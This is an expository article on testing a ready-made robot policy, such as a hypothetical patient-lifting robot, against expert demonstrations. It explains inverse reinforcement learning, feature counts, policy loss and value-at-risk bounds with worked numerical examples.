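# Checking a robot's safety by comparing its policy with expert demonstrations

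## The problem of testing a ready-made policy without a written standard of safety

Policy evaluation through demonstrations checks a robot's behaviour when nobody has written down what good behaviour is. An expert performs the task, and software infers from the recordings what the expert was trying to achieve and avoid, then scores the robot's behaviour by that standard. The method comes from learning from demonstration, a branch of robotics in which people teach machines by showing them a task, but it uses the demonstrations to test an already programmed robot.

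Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, introduce the idea with a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed. The manufacturer designed the robot's policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation, for an average patient. When a patient has a particular kind of back injury, staff must decide whether to let the robot do the lifting. Brown and Niekum propose that an experienced carer demonstrate the lift and that software estimate how far the robot's policy falls short of the best policy by the carer's standard. If the shortfall is small and staff can trust the estimate, they have a reason to use the robot.

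The robot is hypothetical, and the paper's experiments take place in small simulated grid worlds, but real machines have come fairly close to the scenario. *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) describes a prototype that lifts a patient's whole weight along a fixed trajectory, which is a very simple ready-made policy. Its builders tested the transfer with weight plates of up to 96 kg and, for safety, did not try it on human participants. In *Into My Arms* (2026), Miller, Almheiri and colleagues had a humanoid robot move a 15 kg medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human intervention.

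### What a rule or a score can miss

An alternative is to write the standard down and do without the carer. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft certification scheme for healthcare robots, attempts this for the transfer from bed to wheelchair. The robot must break off if an unexpected force exceeds 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag, and must start supporting the patient within 150 milliseconds when the patient tips more than 8 degrees from the planned path. Eide and Holt do not test any robot against these requirements, so the numbers are only proposals. A more serious problem for the ward is that the requirements exclude patients in an active pain episode, who may well include someone with a fresh back injury. A single force limit is also too crude for such a patient, since 50 newtons on a damaged vertebra has a very different effect from 50 newtons on the shoulder.

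Another option is reinforcement learning, in which someone writes a score and software searches for behaviour that earns a high one. The software tries actions, usually in simulation, and gradually favours those that raise the score. The search can settle on high-scoring behaviour that the person who wrote the score would reject. Miller's team saw this in simulation when they trained a baseline robot with a common kind of score, which rewards bringing the patient closer to the wheelchair. They ran the training five times on a longer route with an obstacle. In one run the robot ended up carrying the human model upside-down by the ankles, in two it launched the model into the air, and in one it flipped the model through a full turn. Only one run succeeded. The baseline also gave the software less information about where the robot's body was in relation to the patient, so the score was not the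 only cause of the failures. But in a simpler task with a ball, changing the transport score was enough to make the robot carry the ball instead of throwing it.

Carers know not to carry a patient by the ankles, so it is easy to leave that rule out of a score. Miller and colleagues fixed this omission in theirs by giving no reward for transport whenever chosen points on the robot and the patient were too far apart. With that and some further guidance, the robot carried the human model in much the same way in every run. The researchers also picked the pairs of points by hand to make the transfer more comfortable. Such fixes address faults that somebody has seen or foreseen, so a patient whose lower back cannot take a load would need new ones, and somebody would have to know what to add.

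A carer may know how to handle a patient safely and still be unable to write it out. *Physical Twins* (2026), a paper on mechanical stand-ins for patients, points out that carers can handle a shoulder safely without detailed insight into its muscles and bones. Even when the aims of a task are easy to name, it can be hard to specify how to trade one off against another, as Abbeel and Ng point out about driving in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A lift, for example, should be gentle and should not take too long. Carers balance these aims each time they lift someone, but few could say how many extra seconds a given reduction in pressure is worth.

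### Testing a policy and training one

Most work with demonstrations uses them for training. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a new policy directly to the expert's recorded actions. On the ward, that would mean replacing the factory policy with one trained on the carer's lifts. A test keeps the factory policy unchanged and estimates how good it is for this patient.

Testing a ready-made policy is easy to confuse with testing one learned from demonstrations, because both use the same mathematics. Brown and Niekum's companion paper, *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), uses the same example of a lifting robot, but its robot has learned its policy from demonstrations. The paper describes this as the most natural case, while noting that the method accepts any policy, including one that an engineer tuned by hand. The ward's factory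 policy was made without the carer's recordings, so they provide new evidence about it. If a policy was trained on those recordings, an oddity in them that misled the training can also mislead the test. The main grid-world experiments test policies learned from the demonstrations, so their results are a less direct guide to the ward's decision.

### The lift as a decision process

Comparing a policy with an expert's standard requires a model of the task. The usual choice is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. For the lifting robot, a state might record the position of the patient's trunk and limbs, the angles of the robot's joints and the forces where the two touch. An action is a small movement of the arms. The transition probabilities give the chance of each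 next state after an action. They are needed because the same movement can have different results, since a patient may slump or tense up. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next, so if the patient's growing fatigue affects the lift, the state has to include fatigue.

A *policy* gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The policy being tested is called the *evaluation policy*, regardless of how it was produced.

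A *feature* is a measured property of a state, such as the pressure on the patient's lower back. The *reward function* turns the features into a single number by a weighted sum,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where φ₁(s) to φₖ(s) are the features of state s and the weights w express how much the carer cares about each. A large negative weight on back pressure means that the carer will give up a good deal of speed to avoid it. The form is less restrictive than it looks, since a feature can be any function of the state, for instance one that jumps from 0 to 1 when pressure passes a threshold. What it does require is that somebody choose the features. If nobody measures the twisting of the spine, directly or through some other feature, no set of weights can represent a carer's effort to prevent it.

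The *return* of one lift is the discounted sum of its rewards, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Returns vary with chance and with how the patient is lying. The *value* of a policy is its expected return over both sources of variation.

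A *demonstration* is a record of states and the actions the expert took in them. Recordings of skilled care already exist. Eide and Holt describe a dataset in which 21 occupational therapists perform fifteen care tasks on mannequins, including bed-to-wheelchair transfer, and *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) presents one in which trained clinicians bathe human subjects. But a film of a therapist at work does not meet the formal definition by itself, because the recorded actions must belong to the same set that the robot's policy draws on. Somebody has to translate the human movements into robot movements, or the carer has to give the demonstration by guiding the robot's arms.

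*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function that an expert seems to be pursuing, given the expert's demonstrations and the rest of the decision process. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal.

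Two lifts can differ in every movement and be equally good for the patient, so comparing the robot's movements with the carer's one by one is not a reliable test of safety. The carer also demonstrates only a few lifts from a few starting positions, and a list of those movements gives no guidance for other positions. In *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown (2020) distinguishes between learning how the demonstrator acted and learning why. A reward function inferred from the demonstrations applies to every state in the model, including those the carer never visited.

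### Many rewards fit the same lift

Behaviour does not determine the reward behind it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. The reward has two features, pressure on the lower back, on a scale from 0 to 1, and transit, which equals 1 until the patient is seated and 0 afterwards. Both are undesirable, so their weights are negative. The factory lift takes two steps, with a pressure of 0.5 at each, and the carer's lift takes four, with a pressure of 0.1 at each. With γ = 0.9, the factory lift accumulates 0.95 units of pressure and 1.9 of transit, while the carer's accumulates 0.344 and 3.439. The carer could have lifted either way and chose the slower, gentler lift.

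| Weight on pressure | Weight on transit | Return of factory lift | Return of carer's lift | Shortfall of factory lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.140 | −0.963 | 0.177 |
| −1.6 | −0.4 | −2.280 | −1.926 | 0.354 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.045 | −0.653 | 0.392 |

All four reward functions are consistent with the carer's choice. Doubling the weights doubles the shortfall without changing the ranking of the lifts, so rescaling the reward could make the factory policy look as bad or as harmless as one liked. With all weights at zero, the carer's lift counts as optimal only because every lift ties for best, including one that drops the patient on the floor.

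Brown and Niekum remove both problems by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. The first and last rows of the table both meet that requirement, yet the factory lift is more than twice as bad under one as under the other. In this example, any reward that puts more than about 0.72 of the total weight on pressure makes the carer's lift better, and the shortfall can then be anything from just above zero to 0.61. The staff wanted to know how much worse the factory lift is, but the demonstration shows only which lift the carer prefers.

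Further demonstrations can narrow the range of possible reward functions, for instance by showing what the carer does when the gentle lift would take much longer, but they cannot always narrow it to one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) credits Russell's 1998 paper with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. Brown and Niekum therefore keep a distribution over candidate reward functions and give more probability to those that fit the demonstrations better.

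### Three questions about the robot

With the task in this form, Brown and Niekum pose three questions.

To decide about the patient with the back injury, the ward needs to know whether the robot's current policy is safe. The answer is an upper limit on the policy loss, with a level of confidence in that limit. The policy loss is how far the policy's value falls short of the best achievable under the carer's reward. "Safe" is therefore narrower here than in ordinary speech and means close to the best available by the carer's standard. For some patients, even the best available lift may carry a risk of harm.

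If the factory policy fails, the software can use the carer's recordings to look for a different, safer lift, with a smaller upper limit on its loss.

To decide when there have been enough demonstrations, a person sets a tolerable loss in advance, and the carer keeps demonstrating until the limit falls below it. If that has not happened after a set maximum number of demonstrations, the robot reports failure. The stopping rule matters because each demonstration takes a carer's time and, unless a mannequin is used, puts an injured patient through another lift.

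The answers to the second and third questions depend on the answer to the first. Brown and Niekum's search for a safer policy repeats the loss calculation for every candidate, and their stopping rule repeats it after every new demonstration. An error in this calculation would therefore affect both the choice of a replacement policy and the decision to stop demonstrating.

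## What it means for a policy to be close to the expert's

A tester has to choose what to measure before putting an upper limit on the robot's shortfall. The obvious choice is how often the robot does what the carer would have done (action agreement). The tester can also compare totals for each lift, such as pressure on the back and time in the air (feature counts), or calculate how much worse the robot's lift is by the carer's standard (policy loss). The same robot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

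### Action agreement

To measure action agreement, a tester takes the states in the carer's recordings, computes the robot's action in each one and counts the mismatches. The error rate is

ε = the probability that the robot's action differs from the expert's, in a state drawn from those the expert visits.

Researchers can compare a policy's actions with the expert's without choosing features, inferring a reward or even switching the robot on. Real movements are continuous and almost never match exactly, so researchers usually report the average size of the difference.

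Once the robot is working, its own actions determine which states it reaches. Suppose it pulls slightly too early and the patient's trunk tilts. The carer never let the trunk tilt, so the recordings contain no example of what to do next, and a low error rate on them does not predict what the robot will do. Another mistake can then take the patient even further from anything the carer demonstrated.

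Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how expensive this can get. If a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

expected cost of the robot's policy ≤ expected cost of the expert's policy + T²ε.

As long as the robot has matched the expert, it is still in states that the expert visits, so the chance of at least one mismatch during the task is at most Tε. After a mismatch the robot could be anywhere, and at worst it receives the full penalty at every step, for a total of T. Multiplying the two gives a bound of T²ε on the average extra penalty. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this can reach 10 out of a possible 100. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the robot would average only 0.1 mistakes per run.

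This is an upper limit, but some tasks come close to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before, so a wrong prediction becomes the input for the next one. With the same 100 steps and the same error rate, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes per run. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that a task needs only three states for the cost to grow with the square of T. They also prove that some policies trained on demonstrations, with a suitable training objective, avoid this quadratic growth. That result helps people who train policies, but it does not help a ward that has a factory policy and a measured error rate.

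The extra cost grows more slowly when mistakes can be corrected. Suppose a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately, and the tester measures ε in the states the robot itself reaches. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε. With u = 2, the limit in the example drops from 10 to 0.2. But to measure ε this way, the tester has to run the robot, on a mannequin or in simulation, and ask the carer what they would have done in each state it reaches. And u is small only if the carer could recover within a few steps, which is plausible for a tilted trunk but not for a dropped patient.

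Experiments suggest that the problem also arises outside worst cases. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two driving models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive, although choosing better recordings and a better error measure made prediction error track driving quality more closely. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes the usual comparison with a human driver's actions as a crude measure of safe driving.

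Tasks that involve contact are closer to a lift. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1,700 trials of 281 policies in which a five-fingered hand had to pull a network cable out of one socket and plug it into another. The usual error score on recordings kept out of training had no consistent relation to success. Of 67 measures computed on such recordings, only five reliably tracked success at plugging in, and only within one type of policy. All five described how smooth and direct the predicted movement was. None of the 67 tracked how often the hand picked up the connector, plausibly because grasps fail at first contact. A replayed recording cannot reproduce that moment, or the moment when a lifting robot first touches the patient.

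### Feature counts

A comparison of *feature counts* ignores the individual movements and looks at what they add up to. The feature counts of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the robot follows it:

μ(π) = expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

Each feature has its own count. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the factory lift has counts of 0.95 for pressure and 1.9 for transit, and the carer's lift has 0.344 and 3.439. A tester estimates the carer's counts by averaging over the recorded lifts, and the robot's by running its policy in the model of the task.

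Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature counts, w₁μ₁ + … + wₖμₖ, so two policies with equal counts have equal value whatever the carer's weights are. Abbeel and Ng used this to train policies without having to recover the expert's true reward, and it is equally useful for testing them.

Counts are rarely equal, so a tester needs to know how much a given difference could matter. Let dᵢ be the expert's count for feature i minus the robot's. The robot's shortfall relative to the expert is

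w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ ≤ |w₁||d₁| + … + |wₖ||dₖ| ≤ (|w₁| + … + |wₖ|) × (largest |dᵢ|).

If the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, the shortfall is at most the largest difference in any one feature's count. No smaller limit holds for all such weights, because the shortfall equals this limit when the reward puts all its weight on that feature, with the sign that counts against the robot. Brown and Niekum derive this worst-case bound as an improvement on Abbeel and Ng's, which uses the straight-line distance between the two sets of feature counts and is never smaller.

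For the factory lift, the differences are 0.61 in pressure and 1.54 in transit, so the bound is 1.54. (The straight-line distance is 1.65.) But the reward that produces a shortfall of 1.54 is unrealistic, because it puts a weight of +1 on transit and none on pressure. It describes a carer who likes keeping patients in the air and doesn't care about their back pain. The bound has to allow for this reward because it uses only the totals. Staff know that pressure and delay are both bad. If they rule out positive weights, the worst case puts all the weight on pressure, and the bound falls to 0.61. Syed and Schapire build this kind of knowledge into a training method in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*.

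The worst-case bound limits the policy loss only if the expert is optimal. The inequality limits the robot's shortfall relative to the carer, so if the carer's own lift is 0.2 worse than the best one, the robot's loss can be 0.2 higher than the bound. The recordings must also cover whole lifts. A recording that begins with the patient already half out of bed omits the pressure from the first half, so its totals are not comparable with the robot's. Finally, the estimated counts must be accurate. If the patient happens to tense up in one of three demonstrations, the average shifts, and it can take many lifts for such chance variations to even out.

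### Policy loss

*Policy loss* measures the quantity that the ward cares about directly. Under a reward function R, the loss of the evaluation policy π is

loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the value of π and V*(R) is the value of the best possible policy. Papers usually call it *expected value difference*. Both values average over the possible starting positions, including those the carer never demonstrated. And because the comparison is with the best policy under the carer's reward, a clumsy moment in a demonstration does not lower the standard that the robot has to meet, provided that the reward itself is right.

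That condition is the problem, because nobody knows R. But it helps to see first what a tester could learn from the loss if R were known.

The loss means nothing until the scale of the reward is fixed, which is why the absolute weights have to sum to 1. Even then the number is hard to interpret, and a nurse who hears that the loss is 0.39 cannot tell whether to worry. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and one that picks every action at random:

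normalised loss = (V*(R) − V(π, R)) / (V*(R) − V(random, R)).

The best policy scores 0, a policy that does as well as a random one scores 1, and a policy that does worse than random scores above 1. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the score, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Adding a constant to the reward of every state doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels in both differences.

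With weights of −0.9 on pressure and −0.1 on transit, the carer's lift returns −0.653 and the factory lift −1.045. If random movement returned −4.65, the factory lift would have a normalised loss of 0.392 / 3.997, or about 10%. A percentage is easier to discuss than raw reward, but it depends on how bad random movement is. If random movement returned −8.65, the same lift would have a loss of about 5%, although nothing had changed for the patient. A robot that moves its arms at random under a patient will probably do a great deal of harm, so the denominator is likely to be large here, and a loss of a few per cent could still mean a painful lift. A threshold that suits one task needs to be checked before it is used for another.

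### Four hard cases

The table below uses the two features and the weights of −0.9 and −0.1 to test the measures on robots that are difficult to judge. In the first two rows, the carer's gentle four-step lift is the best available. The third row assumes that a better lift exists. In the last row, the carer is in a hurry and does not perform the gentle lift. The numbers are again invented.

| Robot | Good for the patient? | Matching actions | Largest difference in feature counts | Policy loss |
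| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differs in half its actions, harmlessly | Yes | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Differs once, at the moment of lifting | No | 75% | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Does better than the carer | Yes | 0% | 0.73 | 0 |
| Copies a careless carer | No | 100% | 0 | 0.39 |

**Harmless differences.** At two of the four steps, the robot takes the patient's weight on its left arm where the carer used the right, but the pressure and time are the same. Syed and Schapire give a more general example in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. In every state, an expert chooses at random between two equally good actions. A robot that always picks the same one is just as good as the expert but disagrees with the expert at least half the time, so a test based on action agreement would wrongly reject it.

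Feature counts give the right answer here partly because the tester happened to leave out a feature for the load on each of the patient's shoulders. With those features, the counts would have differed, and the worst-case bound would have treated the difference as a possible harm. The policy loss would still be zero if the load only moved from one shoulder to the other and the carer weighted both shoulders equally.

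**One wrong action.** This robot starts to lift before its arm is fully under the patient's back. In the carer's other three states, it would do what the carer did. The early start leaves the patient badly supported, so the pressure is 0.1 in the starting state and 1 in the three that follow, which gives a count of 2.54 instead of 0.34. This robot still has higher action agreement than the harmless one, 75% to 50%. In a lift of 100 steps, one wrong action would leave the agreement at 99%. Feature counts and policy loss both detect the problem because they measure what happens after the mistake.

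*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared several learned policies on a real robot arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The policy whose actions were closest to the held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position. The human operator had always moved the arm eventually, so no held-out demonstration showed an arm that never moved. When Cowling cut the operator's pause before the first movement from the training recordings, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70.

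That policy had an advantage in the ranking because its score covered a shorter stretch of future movement than most of the others did. But two other policies, which Cowling scored over equal stretches, had almost the same action error (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs. Almost all of that difference in success came from how often the arm started, which action error did not capture. In the runs where the weaker policy did start, versions of it with lower action error tended to succeed more often.

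The robot now seats the patient in three steps instead of four, with the same pressure of 0.1 throughout. Its movements are larger than the carer's, so none of its actions match. Its counts are lower for both pressure and transit, but the worst-case bound is still 0.73 because a carer might conceivably want a longer transfer. Once staff rule that out, they can use the same counts to prove that the robot is better than the carer by at least 0.07, whatever the weights. If three steps is the best anyone can do, the robot's policy loss is zero and the carer's is 0.14.

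Syed and Schapire produced a policy of this kind in a driving simulator. Their "fast" expert drove at top speed, ignored collisions, and had 1.1 collisions per second. A policy trained to match the expert's feature counts also had 1.1. The policy from their own method, which assumed that speed is good and collisions are bad, drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A tester who compared the two policies only by their distance from the expert's feature counts would have preferred the one that crashed more.

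A policy can match a careless expert's perfectly and still be unsafe. Suppose the carer is tired and does the lift in two steps, with a pressure of 0.5 at each, and the robot does the same. The robot's actions and feature counts both match the carer's perfectly. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, a deliberately bad expert hit other cars 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second, and the policy that matched the expert's feature counts did both at the same rates. The policy produced by their own method drove faster than this expert and had no collisions.

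The policy loss of 0.39 in the table is calculated with the weights that the carer would endorse when well rested. Software that has only the tired carer's recordings may not infer those weights. The hurried lift scores higher than the gentle lift whenever pressure has less than about 0.72 of the total weight. With equal weights, for instance, the hurried lift returns −1.43 and the gentle lift −1.89. If the software infers weights like these, it will report a loss of zero for a robot that uses the hurried lift and hurts the patient. The demonstrations used to measure policy loss can be imperfect, as long as the right reward can still be recovered from them.

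### From low loss to safety

In the table, the two good robots match 50% and 0% of the carer's actions, and the two harmful ones match 75% and 100%. Matching the expert's actions is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a low policy loss. A perfect match with a flawless expert would be sufficient, by Ross and Bagnell's inequality, but a ward is unlikely to have either. Action agreement is a poor criterion for passing a robot as safe, but it is an easy way to find the moments when the robot and the carer act differently, so that somebody can look at them.

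Policy loss is right about all four robots because the table uses the right reward and because only pressure and time matter to this imaginary patient. Even then, it is an average over runs, so many good lifts can obscure a very rare disaster unless the disaster's weight is enormous. A harm that no feature measures, such as the spinal twisting mentioned earlier, does not affect policy loss. If the robot's early start twisted the spine instead of pressing on it, the robot's pressure and transit counts would equal the carer's. Its policy loss would then equal that of the carer's own lift under every set of weights, and more demonstrations from even the most careful carer would not change that.

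## Inferring the expert's reward and bounding the robot's loss

If staff knew the carer's reward function, they could calculate the factory policy's loss directly. They have only a few recorded lifts, which fit many reward functions. Brown and Niekum therefore calculate the loss under hundreds of reward functions. Their software picks these at random, favouring those that explain the recordings well. The test's result is a value near the high end of these losses, which the robot's true loss probably does not exceed.

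The method has five steps:

1. Use the demonstrations to work out how probable each reward function is.
2. Draw a large sample of reward functions according to those probabilities.
3. Calculate the policy loss of the robot's policy under each of them.
4. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
5. Report the loss at a position near the top, chosen to allow for sampling error.

### How actions become evidence about rewards

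The first step is Bayesian IRL. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir treat each recorded action as evidence about what the expert wants, which requires an assumption about how experts choose. If the software assumed that the carer always takes the best action, a single slip would rule out the carer's true reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume instead that better actions are more likely:

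P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, b)), where the sum runs over every action b available in state s.

The *softmax*, or Boltzmann, model assumes that an expert in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, under the reward function R. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. With β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert's choices approach optimal ones. With β = 1, an action that is better by 1 unit of return is 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, and one that is better by 3 units is 20 times as likely. Under this model, experts therefore make small mistakes much more often than large ones.

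The software multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions to get the probability of a whole set of demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the expert follows a fixed policy and is not experimenting. That assumption does not hold for a carer who is still learning how a patient reacts and lifts differently the next time.

The software also needs a *prior*, which is the probability of each reward function before anyone has seen a demonstration. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior over all weights whose absolute values add up to 1, so a carer who enjoys hurting patients starts out as plausible as one who avoids it. They wanted to consider as many feasible rewards as possible, but point out that using knowledge of the task would give a better bound. Ramachandran and Amir suggest priors for tasks in which most states hardly matter, or in which a few states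 are goals. A ward could give zero probability to any reward function that gives positive weight to pressure on the back.

Bayes' theorem combines the two ingredients:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R).

The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each reward function after the demonstrations.

### A lift with two candidate rewards

Suppose the carer can lift a patient fast or slowly, and only time and jolting matter. The two candidate reward functions are A, with weights of −0.9 on time and −0.1 on jolting, and B, with weights of −0.1 on time and −0.9 on jolting. The numbers are invented, and each lift counts as a single action.

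| Lift | Time | Jolt | Return under A | Return under B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 1 | 3 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| Slow | 3 | 0 | −2.7 | −0.3 |

Staff don't know at first which reward the carer has, so each has a prior probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The carer lifts slowly. A carer with reward B would do that with probability e^(−0.3) / (e^(−0.3) + e^(−2.8)) = 0.924. A carer with reward A would do it with probability 0.182, since the softmax model allows for lapses. The posterior probability of B is therefore 0.924 / (0.924 + 0.182), or about 0.835. After a second slow lift, updating with the same two probabilities raises it to 0.9625.

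Both the prior and β affect how fast this happens. If staff had initially thought A four times as likely as B, two slow lifts would have raised the probability of B to only 0.865. With equal priors and β = 5, a single slow lift would have raised it to 0.9994.

It is debatable whether the second lift should count. In their experiments, Brown and Niekum delete repeated state-action pairs because they found that the likelihood can be sensitive to some pairs appearing much more often than others. Under that rule, an identical second lift leaves B at 0.835. Counting it makes sense if the carer weighed up the options again, but if the slow lift is a habit, a second recording adds little evidence.

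Given the values in the table, a robot that lifts fast loses nothing under A and 2.5 under B, and one that lifts slowly loses 1.5 under A and nothing under B.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The tester now has a loss for each reward and a probability for each reward, and needs to turn them into one number. The average is too forgiving, since a small chance of a terrible lift can disappear in it. The worst case is too strict, because it may come from a reward that the demonstrations make almost impossible. Brown and Niekum choose something in between, a measure from finance called *value at risk*. At level α it is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α:

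VaR_α = the smallest z for which P(loss ≤ z) ≥ α.

After one slow demonstration, the slow robot's loss is 0 with probability 0.835 and 1.5 with probability 0.165. Because 0.835 is less than 0.95, the 95% value at risk is 1.5. After two demonstrations, the loss is 0 with probability 0.9625, so the value at risk falls to 0. The fast robot's value at risk is 2.5 in both cases.

The slow robot's value at risk drops from 1.5 to 0 after one more lift, which makes the lift seem more informative to staff than it was. The probability of reward A has fallen from 16.5% to 3.75%, crossing the 5% threshold. At 5.1%, the value at risk would still have been 1.5.

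*Conditional value at risk* is the average loss over the worst 5% of the probability. After two demonstrations, that 5% consists of the 3.75% on reward A, with a loss of 1.5, and 1.25% on reward B, with a loss of 0. The average is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.125. Averaging only the losses above the value at risk would give 1.5. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that this method is wrong in general, because the worst 5% can include only part of the probability at a given loss, as it does here with the loss of 0.

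The value at risk falls less abruptly when there are more than two candidates. Suppose the weight on jolt can be anything from 0 to −1, the rest of the weight is on time, and every split is equally likely before any demonstrations. The slow lift is then better whenever jolt has more than 0.4 of the total weight. With β = 1, the slow robot's 95% value at risk is 1.16 after one slow demonstration, 0.40 after two and 0 after three. Its conditional value at risk after three is still 0.38.

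Several authors prefer conditional value at risk for robots. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that value at risk ignores how bad the worst few per cent of outcomes are, which is a problem where rare outcomes are catastrophic. They calculate conditional value at risk from the same kind of sampled reward functions. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) sets out six axioms for a sensible measure of risk in robotics, and conditional value at risk satisfies all of them.

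Sarykalin and colleagues note, however, that estimates of value at risk are more stable than estimates of conditional value at risk, and that ignoring the extreme tail can be an advantage when the model of the tail is poor. In this test, the tail consists of rewards that the carer probably does not have, and their probabilities depend heavily on the prior and on β. Conditional value at risk is therefore more sensitive to a bad choice of either. But both measures are calculated from the same list of losses, so a ward can ask for both, and a large gap between them is a reason to examine the rewards that cause it.

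Both measures describe uncertainty about what the carer wants. The policy loss under each reward is already an average over lifts, so a value at risk of 0 does not mean that 95 out of 100 lifts will go well.

### Drawing the sample

A tester can write down every probability when there are only two candidate rewards, but eight features with continuous weights give infinitely many candidates, so the software draws a sample by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. It starts from some set of weights and proposes a small change. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability, it moves to them. If they have a lower one, it moves with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the old one, and otherwise counts the old weights again. Over a long run, sets of weights appear in the sample in proportion to their posterior probability.

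The lifting example shows why this works. After one slow lift, a chain at reward A always accepts a move to B, while a chain at B accepts a move to A with probability 0.182 / 0.924, or about 0.197. If the chain proposes a switch at every step, in the long run it spends 0.197 / 1.197, or 16.5%, of its time at A, which equals A's posterior probability. The total probability of the demonstrations over all possible rewards would be very hard to compute, but it cancels in the ratio, so the software never has to compute it.

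Every proposal changes Q\*, so the software has to solve the decision process again, which is the slow step. Ramachandran and Amir reduce this computation with a sampler called PolicyWalk, which stores the best policy for the current reward. A small change in the weights usually changes that policy only slightly, so a few corrections are enough to update it. Brown and Niekum adapt the sampler so that the absolute values of the weights always add up to 1. Each proposal goes through the features in pairs and shifts 0.01 of weight from one feature in the pair to the other.

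They run the chain for 10,000 steps and discard the first 100 (the *burn-in*), which may still reflect the arbitrary starting point. They keep only every 20th step of the rest, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. That leaves 9,900 / 20 = 495 reward functions.

The software then calculates the policy loss under each of the 495 sets of weights. Finding the value of the robot's policy takes little computation when the tester has a model of the task, because the tester calculates the robot's feature counts once and reuses them with every set of weights.

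### Reading off the bound

In a sorted list of 495 losses, the 95% point is at position 471, since 0.95 × 495 = 470.25. Reporting that loss would be risky. The sample may contain too few large losses by chance, and then the reported value would be too low. Brown and Niekum allow for this by moving further up the list, to position

k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up,

where N is the number of samples and z depends on the desired confidence (1.645 for 95%). The reasoning is that each sampled loss falls below the true value at risk with probability α. The number that do so therefore varies around Nα with a standard deviation of √(Nα(1 − α)), and the formula goes 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. With the numbers above,

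k = 470.25 + 1.645 × 4.849 − 0.5 = 477.7, which rounds up to 478.

The bound is the 478th smallest loss, and 17 of the sampled losses are larger.

The formula approximates a binomial distribution by a normal one. Trinh and colleagues derive the position from the binomial distribution itself, which gives 93.8% confidence for the 478th loss and 96.2% for the 479th, the first to exceed 95%. The difference of one position hardly matters in practice. The 478th loss falls 1.2 percentage points short of 95%, whereas the general guarantee that Brown and Niekum cite for the approximation allows an error of up to 16 points at this sample size.

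One 95% in the result is the level of the value at risk, which reflects uncertainty about the carer's reward, and the other is the confidence in the estimate, which reflects chance in the sampling. A tester can improve the estimate by drawing more samples. With 9,900 independent samples, the bound would sit 95.4% of the way up the list instead of 96.6%. But only more demonstrations or better prior knowledge can reduce the uncertainty about the carer's reward.

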